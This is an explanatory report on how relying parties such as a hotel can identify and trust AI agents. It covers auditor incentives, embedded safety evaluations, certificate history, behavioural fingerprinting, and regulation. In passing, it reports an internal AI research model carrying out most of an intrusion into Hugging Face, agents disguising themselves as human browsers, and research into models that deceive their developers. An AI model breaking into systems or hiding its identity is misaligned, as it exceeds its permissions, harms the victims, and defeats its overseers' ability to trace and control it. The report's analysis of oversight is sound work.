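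Shopping for auditors makes a pass much less informative. An unsound agent has a 20% chance of passing each audit, so its chance of passing at least one of five independent audits is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Nearly every sound agent will also pass at least one, so a single pass no longer distinguishes sound agents from unsound ones well. The hotel would need to know how many audits E had commissioned, and E has no reason to disclose that.

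The last row applies when a seal attracts less trustworthy customers, as the TRUSTe privacy seal did. The hotel should then start from worse than even odds, and a pass from the same auditor is much weaker evidence.

Real attestors are often partly dependent even when they don't copy each other outright. A registry and an auditor may both rely on the same company documents from E. Two auditors may use the same published tests, which the agent's builder has also seen. C's signature and the chip's report may come from the same machine, so one break-in could corrupt both. Sharif also warns about agents that vouch for each other to raise their scores, and about operators who create many agents to dilute bad reports.

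Another problem is that the hotel may need attestations about several different facts to all be true, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with their number. If the owner, model, tools, instructions and test results are each 95% likely to be as stated, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

### What an auditor's report covers

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators unusually deep access. These audits show how much an auditor can see under good conditions, but the hotel can still learn little from them about the particular agent contacting it.

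According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has access similar to an employee's. The six members have company computers and office space, and staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories.

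METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out nearly four months after the date it covered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on its word.

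OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four assessors on 16 November. A six-person team from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

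The terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Transluce found a problem with a similar model, it could not warn Hugging Face in its public report.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish what it learns from talking to staff only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. A statement published because OpenAI attested to it would appear in an outside auditor's report but still be OpenAI's word, so a careful reader would count it as only one attestation.

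Time also limits what outside researchers can vouch for. Those who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a reason for caution about the new programme. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the limitation themselves.

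Even an unrestricted audit of this kind would not cover E's booking agent. METR describes an earlier exercise with several companies, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, as "entity-based rather than model-specific". There are good reasons to audit companies this way. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise earlier, and that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures. But even if L passed such an audit, B could have fine-tuned the model afterwards, and E could have added a payment tool this morning. Chan and colleagues point out that auditing companies may achieve little if many users modify and deploy agents themselves.

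An auditor could get closer to the instance by testing E's finished agent and signing the hashes of its weights, code, standing instructions and tool list. Hardware at C and E could then attest that the running versions matched. Together, these would show the hotel that the tested configuration was the one making the booking, which neither attestor could show alone. The hotel still wouldn't know how that configuration would respond to a malicious hotel review the auditor hadn't tried. Chan and colleagues advise against certifying more than anyone can feasibly know, and doubt that anyone can yet give a useful bound on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

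### Lessons from website certificates

Many of these problems have already arisen with website certificates, which come in three grades. For domain validation, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the web address, usually with an automatic test. Organisation validation adds a check that the named organisation exists. Extended validation follows a stricter standard procedure, which covers the company's registration, its address and the applicant's right to act for it.

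Browsers used to show a company's name beside the address if its site had an extended validation certificate. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate in that name for about $177. The payments company Stripe is registered in another state. The certificate authority had done nothing wrong, since Carroll's company existed, but a visitor would have taken his site for the payments company's. Chrome and Firefox made the name less prominent in 2019, after research suggested that it did little to protect users.

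Agent credentials could avoid part of this. A Legal Entity Identifier is unique to one company, so it would distinguish the two companies named Stripe. The hotel's software can also apply a rule every time, whereas people rarely notice a small change in an address bar. But the rule can rely only on what the grade establishes, and all three grades concern a company's identity rather than its honesty.

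The failure of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, was more serious. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for Google's websites. Someone then used that certificate to intercept Google traffic, mostly from Iran, where about 300,000 internet addresses were affected. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. The break-in became known in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google used.

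Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within a month. That penalty did nothing for the people in Iran, and it also hurt honest customers. Many Dutch government websites depended on DigiNotar, so Microsoft delayed the update that blocked it in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace their certificates. A registry that vouched for millions of agents would be even harder to cut off.

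Browsers at the time accepted a certificate for any website from any authority they trusted, so Google's security depended on the weakest authority. Agent credentials would have the same weakness if a hotel accepted any claim from any attestor on its list. The hotel could limit the damage by trusting each attestor only for certain claims, such as company names from GLEIF's issuers and measurements from a chip maker.

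DigiNotar could not list the certificates it had signed, because the intruder had tampered with its records. The main remedy was public logs. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to logs that anyone can monitor, and since 2018 Chrome has generally rejected new certificates that are not in one. In 2015, Google found a logged certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it during testing. After further problems, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

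These logs work well because domain owners can recognise false certificates for their own domains. A false audit is harder to spot, because if an auditor logged a pass for E's agent without testing it, E would have no reason to complain and nobody else would know. A log could still help with auditor shopping if auditors had to record every audit before starting it, since an entry with no result would suggest a failure that E preferred not to publish.

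### Who checks the attestors, and who pays them

Certificate authorities answer to outside auditors and to browser makers, which can remove them from the list of trusted authorities. Auditors had approved DigiNotar before the break-in, so the browser makers' power to remove an authority has probably mattered more. Agents have no equivalent of the browser maker yet, so each hotel would have to keep its own list of acceptable attestors or adopt one from a large platform, which would then have considerable power over both agents and attestors.

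AI companies still make many of the decisions about their own outside evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's terms vary widely across three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

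In its defence, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That is fair for a first attempt, but it is also a reason for relying parties to read an audit's terms before its conclusions.

Financial ties can compromise an auditor even if nobody interferes with its report. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its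 pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Accenture is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Accenture may be too large for this to make it dependent on Anthropic, but it still has a valuable relationship to protect. Critics of private auditing see the same conflict of interest as in accounting, and some want government regulation instead.

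Donations can fund deep studies of a few companies but are unlikely to fund audits of a million booking agents, so someone in the market would have to pay. If deployers pay, auditors have a reason to be lenient, and if hotels pay, each has a reason to wait for another to commission the audit. A levy on all deployers, with a regulator or an industry body assigning the auditors, would weaken both incentives but would give the assigning body a good deal of power.

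Liability is another way to make attestors careful. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 agents and wrongly passes 100 of the 500 that are unsound. Better tests would cut that to 50. If each unsound agent that passes causes $10,000 of harm on average, the better tests prevent $500,000 of harm and are worth up to $500 per audit. An auditor that isn't liable for any of the harm has little reason to spend the money, especially if its customers would prefer to pass the audit.

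Certificate authorities already face some liability for the certificates they issue. Under the industry's rules for extended validation, an authority may not cap its liability below $2,000 per customer or relying party for each certificate. The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and certificates, makes providers liable for harm they cause deliberately or through negligence. It presumes that providers with "qualified" status, the highest grade, are at fault unless they prove otherwise. Liability for certificates about agents is still unsettled, and Chan and colleagues list recourse for mistaken certificates among the problems that need research.

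Unlimited liability would probably drive out some of the attestors that relying parties most need. A non-profit that charges nothing has no fees to pay claims with, and a commercial auditor might protect itself by signing statements too narrow to be useful. It would be more reasonable to make each attestor liable only for what it could have observed. A registry would pay if it never checked who controlled E's domain, and an auditor would pay if it reported tests it hadn't run. If E added a dangerous tool the day after an honest audit, the hotel's claim would be against E.

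## Identifying agents that show no credential

Attestors can't help the hotel identify an agent that shows no credential, and few agents showed one when researchers last surveyed them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Seven agents had a published list of the internet addresses they use and a stable user-agent string, the line of text in which visiting software names itself. Six used a string like an ordinary Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30.

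The researchers relied on documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice that they are AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms to businesses generally leave that choice to the deployer. If E had built its booking agent on such a platform, E would decide whether the hotel learns that it is dealing with an AI.

Newer figures count traffic instead of products, and most come from companies that sell bot detection. One such company, DataDome, estimates that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly and that 80% of websites don't check. On its network, requests from agents that work through a real browser rose from 12.5 million in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Help Net Security, 2026). A third of September's requests came from Muse, Meta's personal agent.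 Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but few are signed so far, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

### False names and ordinary browsers

Impostors already use the names of well-known agents. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that this was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that the security company Cequence counted across five industries that week.

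If an agent's maker publishes the IP addresses the agent uses, a website can catch impostors by checking a visitor's address against them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish addresses for most of their automated visitors listed in Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026). The check doesn't work for Anthropic's Claude Code when it runs on a user's own device, because the requests then come from the user's address.

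Real agents can also pass as people. In September, a large telecom company began seeing visitors that logged in, passed an extra security check and reviewed bills while identifying themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. The company noticed the pattern after a browser update. Its customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers together. The traffic had appeared the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, so the company could make a good guess at who deployed it. The company let the traffic continue because it seemed harmless, but kept monitoring it. A single agent run by one person at home would not produce this pattern.

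### What a website can observe

When a visitor doesn't reliably identify itself, a website can look at how it connects and behaves. To open an encrypted connection, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies from program to program. Each request also carries headers, including the user-agent string and often the preferred language, and contradictions between them suggest automation. The server can also time the requests, since an agent often pauses while its model chooses the next step and then acts in a burst.

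A script on a web page can record mouse movements, keystrokes and scrolling. People tend to move the pointer continuously and type unevenly, while many agents jump straight to a button or fill in a field all at once. Researchers call the combined evidence a fingerprint, although it is much less stable than a human fingerprint.

For *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues built a website to test how well this works. Its seven pages contained small exercises, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. The researchers sent six agents through the site 30 times each. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern ran on the same OpenAI model, and the other three were OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own agents. For comparison, 30 people did the same exercises, and three traditional crawlers, which follow links and copy pages, made 30 visits each.

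Kang and colleagues then trained a classifier that combines the guesses of 200 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the visitor pressed more than ten keys, that leads to a guess about who is visiting. In each of 30 rounds, they trained the classifier on 29 visits of each kind and tested it on the remaining one.

They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose ten visits come from Claude, and the classifier labels 12 visits as Claude, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, or about 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The score is:

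F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

The table gives the F1 score averaged over the kinds of visitor. A perfect classifier would score 1. The last column leaves out the crawlers, which were easy to recognise.

| Evidence | Average F1 with crawlers | Average F1 without crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Connection details | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Request headers | 0.79 | 0.70 |
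| Mouse and keyboard behaviour | Not tested | 1.00 |
| All four | Not tested | 1.00 |

The classifier identified every agent and person correctly, both with all the evidence and with behaviour alone. Connection details and headers barely separated OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's agents, and the classifier never identified Google's correctly from either.

These scores depend on seeing the whole visit, but a website may want to act sooner. After three requests, the average F1 was just over 60%. Random guessing among six agents and a person would score about 14%, so the result is useful evidence but too weak to justify blocking anyone. Kang and colleagues suggest that websites show a harmless page first and decide what else to show once they have seen more of the visit.

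### A larger test with similar results

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes a larger experiment. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each to a test site, where they booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

Using only browser and device details, the classifier on average had an F1 of 0.82 and missed about 16% of the visits of each kind, partly because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. Using only behaviour, it had an F1 of 0.9994, and using both, it made no errors. It came close to its best score after about a minute of browsing.

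Ordinary defences do worse. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free bot controls, they fully blocked only one of the seven agents. That agent, Manus, is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by name. DataDome tested popular websites with ten simulated bots, and about 65% of the sites detected none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026).

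Part of the problem may be that many detectors have only two categories, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors, and three of them misclassified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. When they added "agent" as a third category, these errors disappeared. However, their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agent filled in forms and read pages, so the detectors may partly have learned to distinguish the tasks. The signal that identified the agent also came from the software controlling the browser rather than the AI model, so an ordinary script using that software might look much the same.

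### Why accuracy would fall on a real website

All these classifiers choose from a fixed list. If the hotel's list contains seven agents and an eighth visits, the classifier will label it as one of the seven or as a person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't identify unfamiliar agents.

New tasks also cause errors. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score based on behaviour fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Kang and colleagues' perfect score may depend even more on their own site, which had exercises that a hotel's website, for example, would not have. Four of their agents skipped the last exercise in all 30 runs, and the classifier could use the list of pages each visitor had opened.

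The human comparison was narrow too. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use one of the researchers' laptops, so the connection evidence for "human" may partly reflect that laptop. The sample was also small. By the same calculation used for replay checks, 30 correct results are consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5%.

Even a much lower error rate matters on a busy site. Suppose 10,000 people and 500 agents visit the hotel's website in a day. A classifier that catches every agent but mistakes 2% of people for agents would flag 700 visitors, and 200 of them (29%) would be people.

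Fingerprints also change when companies update their agents. ChatGPT Agent's browser details varied during Wang and colleagues' experiment, probably because OpenAI had changed the system. ChatGPT Agent also pasted text into forms, while the OpenAI agent in Kang and colleagues' study typed one character at a time. The hotel would have to keep collecting new examples, including some from agents it had never heard of.

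People can also imitate fingerprints deliberately. At present this is harder than it sounds, because the imitator has to make the different kinds of evidence agree. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) could distinguish six agents using single requests, and found that settings meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to detect. But their human baseline came from only two machines, and Kang and colleagues left tests against a determined imitator for later work. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which today's signals weaken.

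### From a type of agent to a responsible party

Even a correct fingerprint identifies only a type of agent. If E and a fraudster both run Browser Use on similar rented servers, the hotel may be unable to tell their visits apart, and it learns nothing about the customer behind either visit. Some of the evidence is about the machine instead of the agent. In Kang and colleagues' study, the connection signal that most consistently divided the agents into groups probably reflected the computers they ran on.

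An agent's internet address can help trace it further. If the agent runs on a rented server, the address points to the hosting company, which may know who rented the machine. An agent on F's own computer uses F's address, as Fayolle and colleagues point out, so it benefits from any good reputation that address has. The internet provider may know whose connection it is, but the hotel usually can't find out without legal help.

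These records matter most when someone downloads a model's open weights to run an agent anonymously. Attackers already run their own or modified models that don't identify themselves as AI, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). Every agent in Wang and colleagues' study needed a paid subscription or credits from a model provider, so a payment record probably existed for each, but a downloaded model needs neither. Text-only tests might suggest which model an agent uses, but they wouldn't identify who runs it, since thousands of people may have the same file.

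An investigator would have to start from what the agent used. A rented server usually has an account, a payment and a connection log. If the agent sent email or bought something, the email company or bank has records too. The hotel may also have a guest's name and card number. These records don't prove who directed the agent, because the card may be stolen, the account may be in a false name, or a criminal may have taken over someone else's computer. Companies also delete logs, and a hosting company abroad may not answer. Investigators therefore have a reasonable chance of identifying a careless operator but a poorer chance if the operator is careful, as Hugging Face might have found if OpenAI had not come forward.

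### Giving unidentified agents less access

The hotel doesn't need to find the operator if it can limit what an unidentified agent does. It could let such agents view rooms and prices at a limited rate, require advance payment for bookings, and refuse changes to existing bookings without a login. Many websites already restrict logins and transactions more tightly than public pages.

Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. These checks would hardly affect most agents. Help Net Security reports that in Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits in October, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, where an impostor can do the most harm.

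In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) oppose blocking all agents and argue that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, subject to rate limits. This is fair to people who would otherwise lose access just by using an agent. But someone could run 1,000 agents at once, and equal access for each agent could give them far more than one person's share. Bandara and colleagues also want agents to declare whom they represent, which some people may not want to reveal.

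A rule aimed only at agents also rewards pretending to be human. An agent that admits what it is but gives no name would get less access than one that passes as a person. The hotel can avoid this by applying the same limits to every unidentified visitor, human or not, so that an agent loses nothing by saying it is one.

This still disadvantages people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone leaving a violent partner might want an agent to find a room without giving a name. Under the hotel's rule, the agent could search but might be unable to book, since paying in advance usually reveals who is paying. A pseudonym from a registry would help only if that person trusted the registry. The traffic reports count requests, not people, so they don't show how many legitimate users such rules turn away. The harm is probably small at one hotel among many, but it would be much greater at a bank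 or a public service with no alternative.

Checking for agents can also reduce the privacy of people who don't use them. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session, because browsing habits are distinctive. The hotel could record mouse and keyboard behaviour only on its payment and account pages, but it would have less evidence for its decision.

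## Who requires agents to be identified

A hotel can set its own terms for agents that visit its website, but only a law could require every agent to identify itself. People who discuss such laws often confuse three duties: to disclose that one is an AI, to say which AI, and to say who is responsible for it.

Suppose E's booking agent telephones the hotel's receptionist. The agent could satisfy a duty to disclose by saying "This is an automated assistant", but the receptionist still wouldn't know whom to call if the booking went wrong. To say which AI it is, the agent would have to give something like a registered name and version number, and to say who answers for it, it would have to name E and perhaps F, the customer.

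### Laws and government plans

| Place | Measure | Duty | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Disclose that it is an AI | The system's provider | In force since August 2026 |
| EU | AI Act, registration of high-risk systems | Say which AI and who answers for it | The provider, and deployers in the public sector | Not yet, under a May 2026 agreement to wait until December 2027 |
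| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | Know which agent acted and who is accountable | Organisations that use agents | Published but voluntary |
| China | Registration platform and interconnection standard | Say which AI and who built it | Companies that build or connect agents | Platform planned; the standard alone creates no general duty |
| Estonia | Digital identity for agents | Say who answers for it | People and companies that use agents in government portals | Planned |
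| United States | NIST project on agent identity | Give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | Nobody | Guidance in preparation |

The EU requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. In the travel example, the provider would be D, which built the agent, or possibly E, which offers it under its own name. The rule covers only dealings with people, so it would apply to the agent's call to the receptionist but not to a booking it makes through the hotel's software. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one, and so may not realise that it is unusually easy to manipulate.

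The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to register them in an EU database with the provider's name and contact details. Each entry describes a type of system rather than a particular instance, and an ordinary hotel-booking agent is not on the high-risk list.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. It advises organisations to extend the identity management they already use for staff accounts and permissions to their agents. An organisation could then find out which of its agents made a bad hotel booking and who was accountable for it, but the hotel would benefit only if the organisation passed this on.

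China's plans come closest to a general duty to identify which AI is acting. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, calls for a central platform that would list each agent's developer, interfaces, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. China has also announced a seven-part national standard for connecting agents, with a single identity management system, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The standards committee is working on identifiers for an agent's software package and for each running instance. But the call for a platform does not oblige anyone to register, and companies usually have to follow a technical standard only when a law or contract refers to it.

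Estonia's plan has changed since its announcement. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, approved a proposal for "AI ID codes". Each agent would receive limited powers, such as permission only to view data or to pay up to a set amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). At present an agent has to use a person's entire digital identity to act, according to Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente*. Michal did not give a starting date or explain who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

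In *Built for Delegation*, a personal commentary, Ilves (2026) argues that Estonia's plan would only extend the system Estonians already use to delegate authority and, contrary to some headlines, would not grant agents rights or legal personhood. Later reporting supports this reading. According to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, agents would get no personal identification code but could act for someone in government portals, and that person would remain responsible. The plan now deals more with who is responsible for an agent than with identifying the agent itself.

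### NIST's project in the United States

Some US states have disclosure rules. California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Federal work on agent identity centres on NIST, which writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to test existing identity standards on agents. They mostly ask questions, including what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should last or exist only for one task, how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action, and how a company can link that action to a human's approval. They also ask about agents that gain new tools,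 because such an agent might combine data from several sources into an answer that its user has no right to see, even if the user may see some of the data separately.

The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, which creates and removes identities across systems. Booth and colleagues proposed starting with agents inside an organisation, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or write software. They left out agents from untrusted outside sources. The hotel would therefore have learned little about E's agents, though E might have learned how to manage them.

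Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said it received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). More respondents favoured adapting existing standards for agents than creating new ones. Galluzzo also said that NIST normally starts this kind of work when standards are much more mature.

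NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that drew on the responses, says people commonly share their passwords with agents. A service then can't distinguish the agent from the person, and the person can't easily show that they didn't make a particular purchase. Companies can give their agents separate credentials, but NIST considers consumer agents harder because a shop has little control over the identity a visitor uses.

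NIST has since published several things:

- On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. These apply to online identity generally, not just to agents.
- On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles with three colleagues. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.
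- In early November, NIST reported on a May workshop about AI incidents. Participants wanted better control of agents' credentials and detailed records of deployed models and agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services.

The October principles cover consumer agents as well as those inside companies, so the project is now closer to addressing the hotel's problem. But NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). NIST plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples.

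The demonstrations had not begun by mid-November. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and listed a draft project description among the later steps. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

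NIST's principles describe what an identity system should achieve. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also sets out which company should do what. This non-binding statement of research priorities followed a conference in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, including "traceable identity".

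Under this principle, each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that expire, cover only certain actions and can't be transferred to another agent. These should let the hotel check whom it is dealing with, let an investigator attribute an action to an agent, and help someone intervene when an agent malfunctions.

| Party | Travel example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
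| Model developer | L, and B for its own version | Supply verifiable information about the model's origin and abilities, and announce major changes such as fine-tuning |
| Agent developer | D | Build the systems that issue and check credentials, and let the agent prove who authorised it and for what |
| Deployer | E | Set identity rules that suit the agent's work, and renew its credentials when the agent or its model changes |
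| Cloud platform | C, or whoever hosts the agent | Tie credentials to a trusted environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere |

Cloud companies have already built some of the tools for identifying agents. Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity and ties it to the environment where the agent runs. Alibaba Cloud sells an identity service that covers agents from prototype to deployment.

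The other parties can do their work only if they are told about changes made earlier in the chain. If B fine-tunes its model again and tells nobody, E won't know that it should renew the agent's credentials. L may not know who has downloaded its weights, so it can't be relied on to warn E either. The hotel has no task in this scheme, although the credentials achieve little if relying parties such as the hotel don't check them.

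Another difficulty is that an agent can keep running after its user logs out. Suppose F asks the agent to watch hotel prices for a month and then logs out. The companion report says organisations need a clear policy on whether the agent's credential expires, transfers or needs F's approval again, but leaves the choice to them.

### Identification as a condition of business

Even without a law, a bank or a shop can refuse to deal with an agent that won't identify itself. Payment networks have started to do this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register before they can pay. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, approved agents sign their requests to shops, much as in Web Bot Auth.

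These companies have a direct interest in preventing fraud. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. But a card number is weak evidence of who sent the agent because, as Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove pointed out at the same event, cards are not strongly tied to an identity.

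Marketplaces can write the requirement into their terms of use and sue to enforce it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. If agents had a right to visit as their users, smaller shops would also find it harder to demand identification.

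An insurer that covered E for its agents' mistakes would also want to know which agents it was covering, and could exclude losses from unregistered ones. This is plausible but not an established practice.

Other companies are building tools that would make such demands easier. x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a website ask an agent to show who authorised its actions. Proof has connected it to ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *Building resilience into digital identity takes on new urgency*. The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, whose backers include Google, IBM and Wayfair, records the terms of a deal between agents, the law that governs it and how to settle a dispute. The hotel could use x401 to find out who stood behind a booking and the Legal Context Protocol to find out where to complain. These launches don't show how many businesses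 require agents to be identified.

### Why a deployer would volunteer

In 2024, when almost no agents had IDs, Chan and colleagues expected that pressure on deployers to attach them would come from others, such as online services and large companies. Services could slow down visitors without an ID, or ask for one from any visitor that failed a CAPTCHA. They could also require an ID to use plugins, which are software connections made for AI systems. Plugins would have been useful because agents at the time struggled with ordinary web pages. Large companies could avoid agents without IDs, and software could warn people about those agents.

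Chan and colleagues had a precedent in HTTPS, the encrypted connection that website certificates make possible. HTTPS became the norm without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned visitors about sites that lacked it.

Later evidence supports part of this argument. More companies have signed their agents' web requests since the end of 2025, probably partly because they hoped to get better access to websites.

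The argument about plugins is weaker now that many agents use ordinary websites through real browsers. An agent that can book through the same page as a person gains less from a special connection that requires an ID. An agent that has F's password gains even less, because it already has all of F's access. NIST concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

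The comparison with HTTPS also has limits. A few browser makers could put a warning in front of almost every visitor, but agents have no equivalent gatekeeper. HTTPS also gave websites a secure connection, whereas an agent that identifies itself may be blocked, or its deployer may be blamed for an accident that nobody could otherwise have traced. DataDome estimates that most websites don't check agents' identities, so on those sites a deployer would take these risks without any benefit. Deployers seem to identify their agents voluntarily when doing so gets them access they can't easily get another way.

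### Mandates or voluntary adoption

The best argument for a mandate is that commercial pressure works only on agents that need a business's cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need its approval, and the victim of a scam call can't set terms for the caller. A law could require deployers to mark all traffic from their agents. Hugging Face might then have known whom to contact on the first day, provided that OpenAI's network added the mark and the agents couldn't remove it. A mandate would also protect honest deployers from losing business to rivals whose agents pass as people. Rinearson welcomes the industry's protocols but thinks trust will need regulation in the long term.

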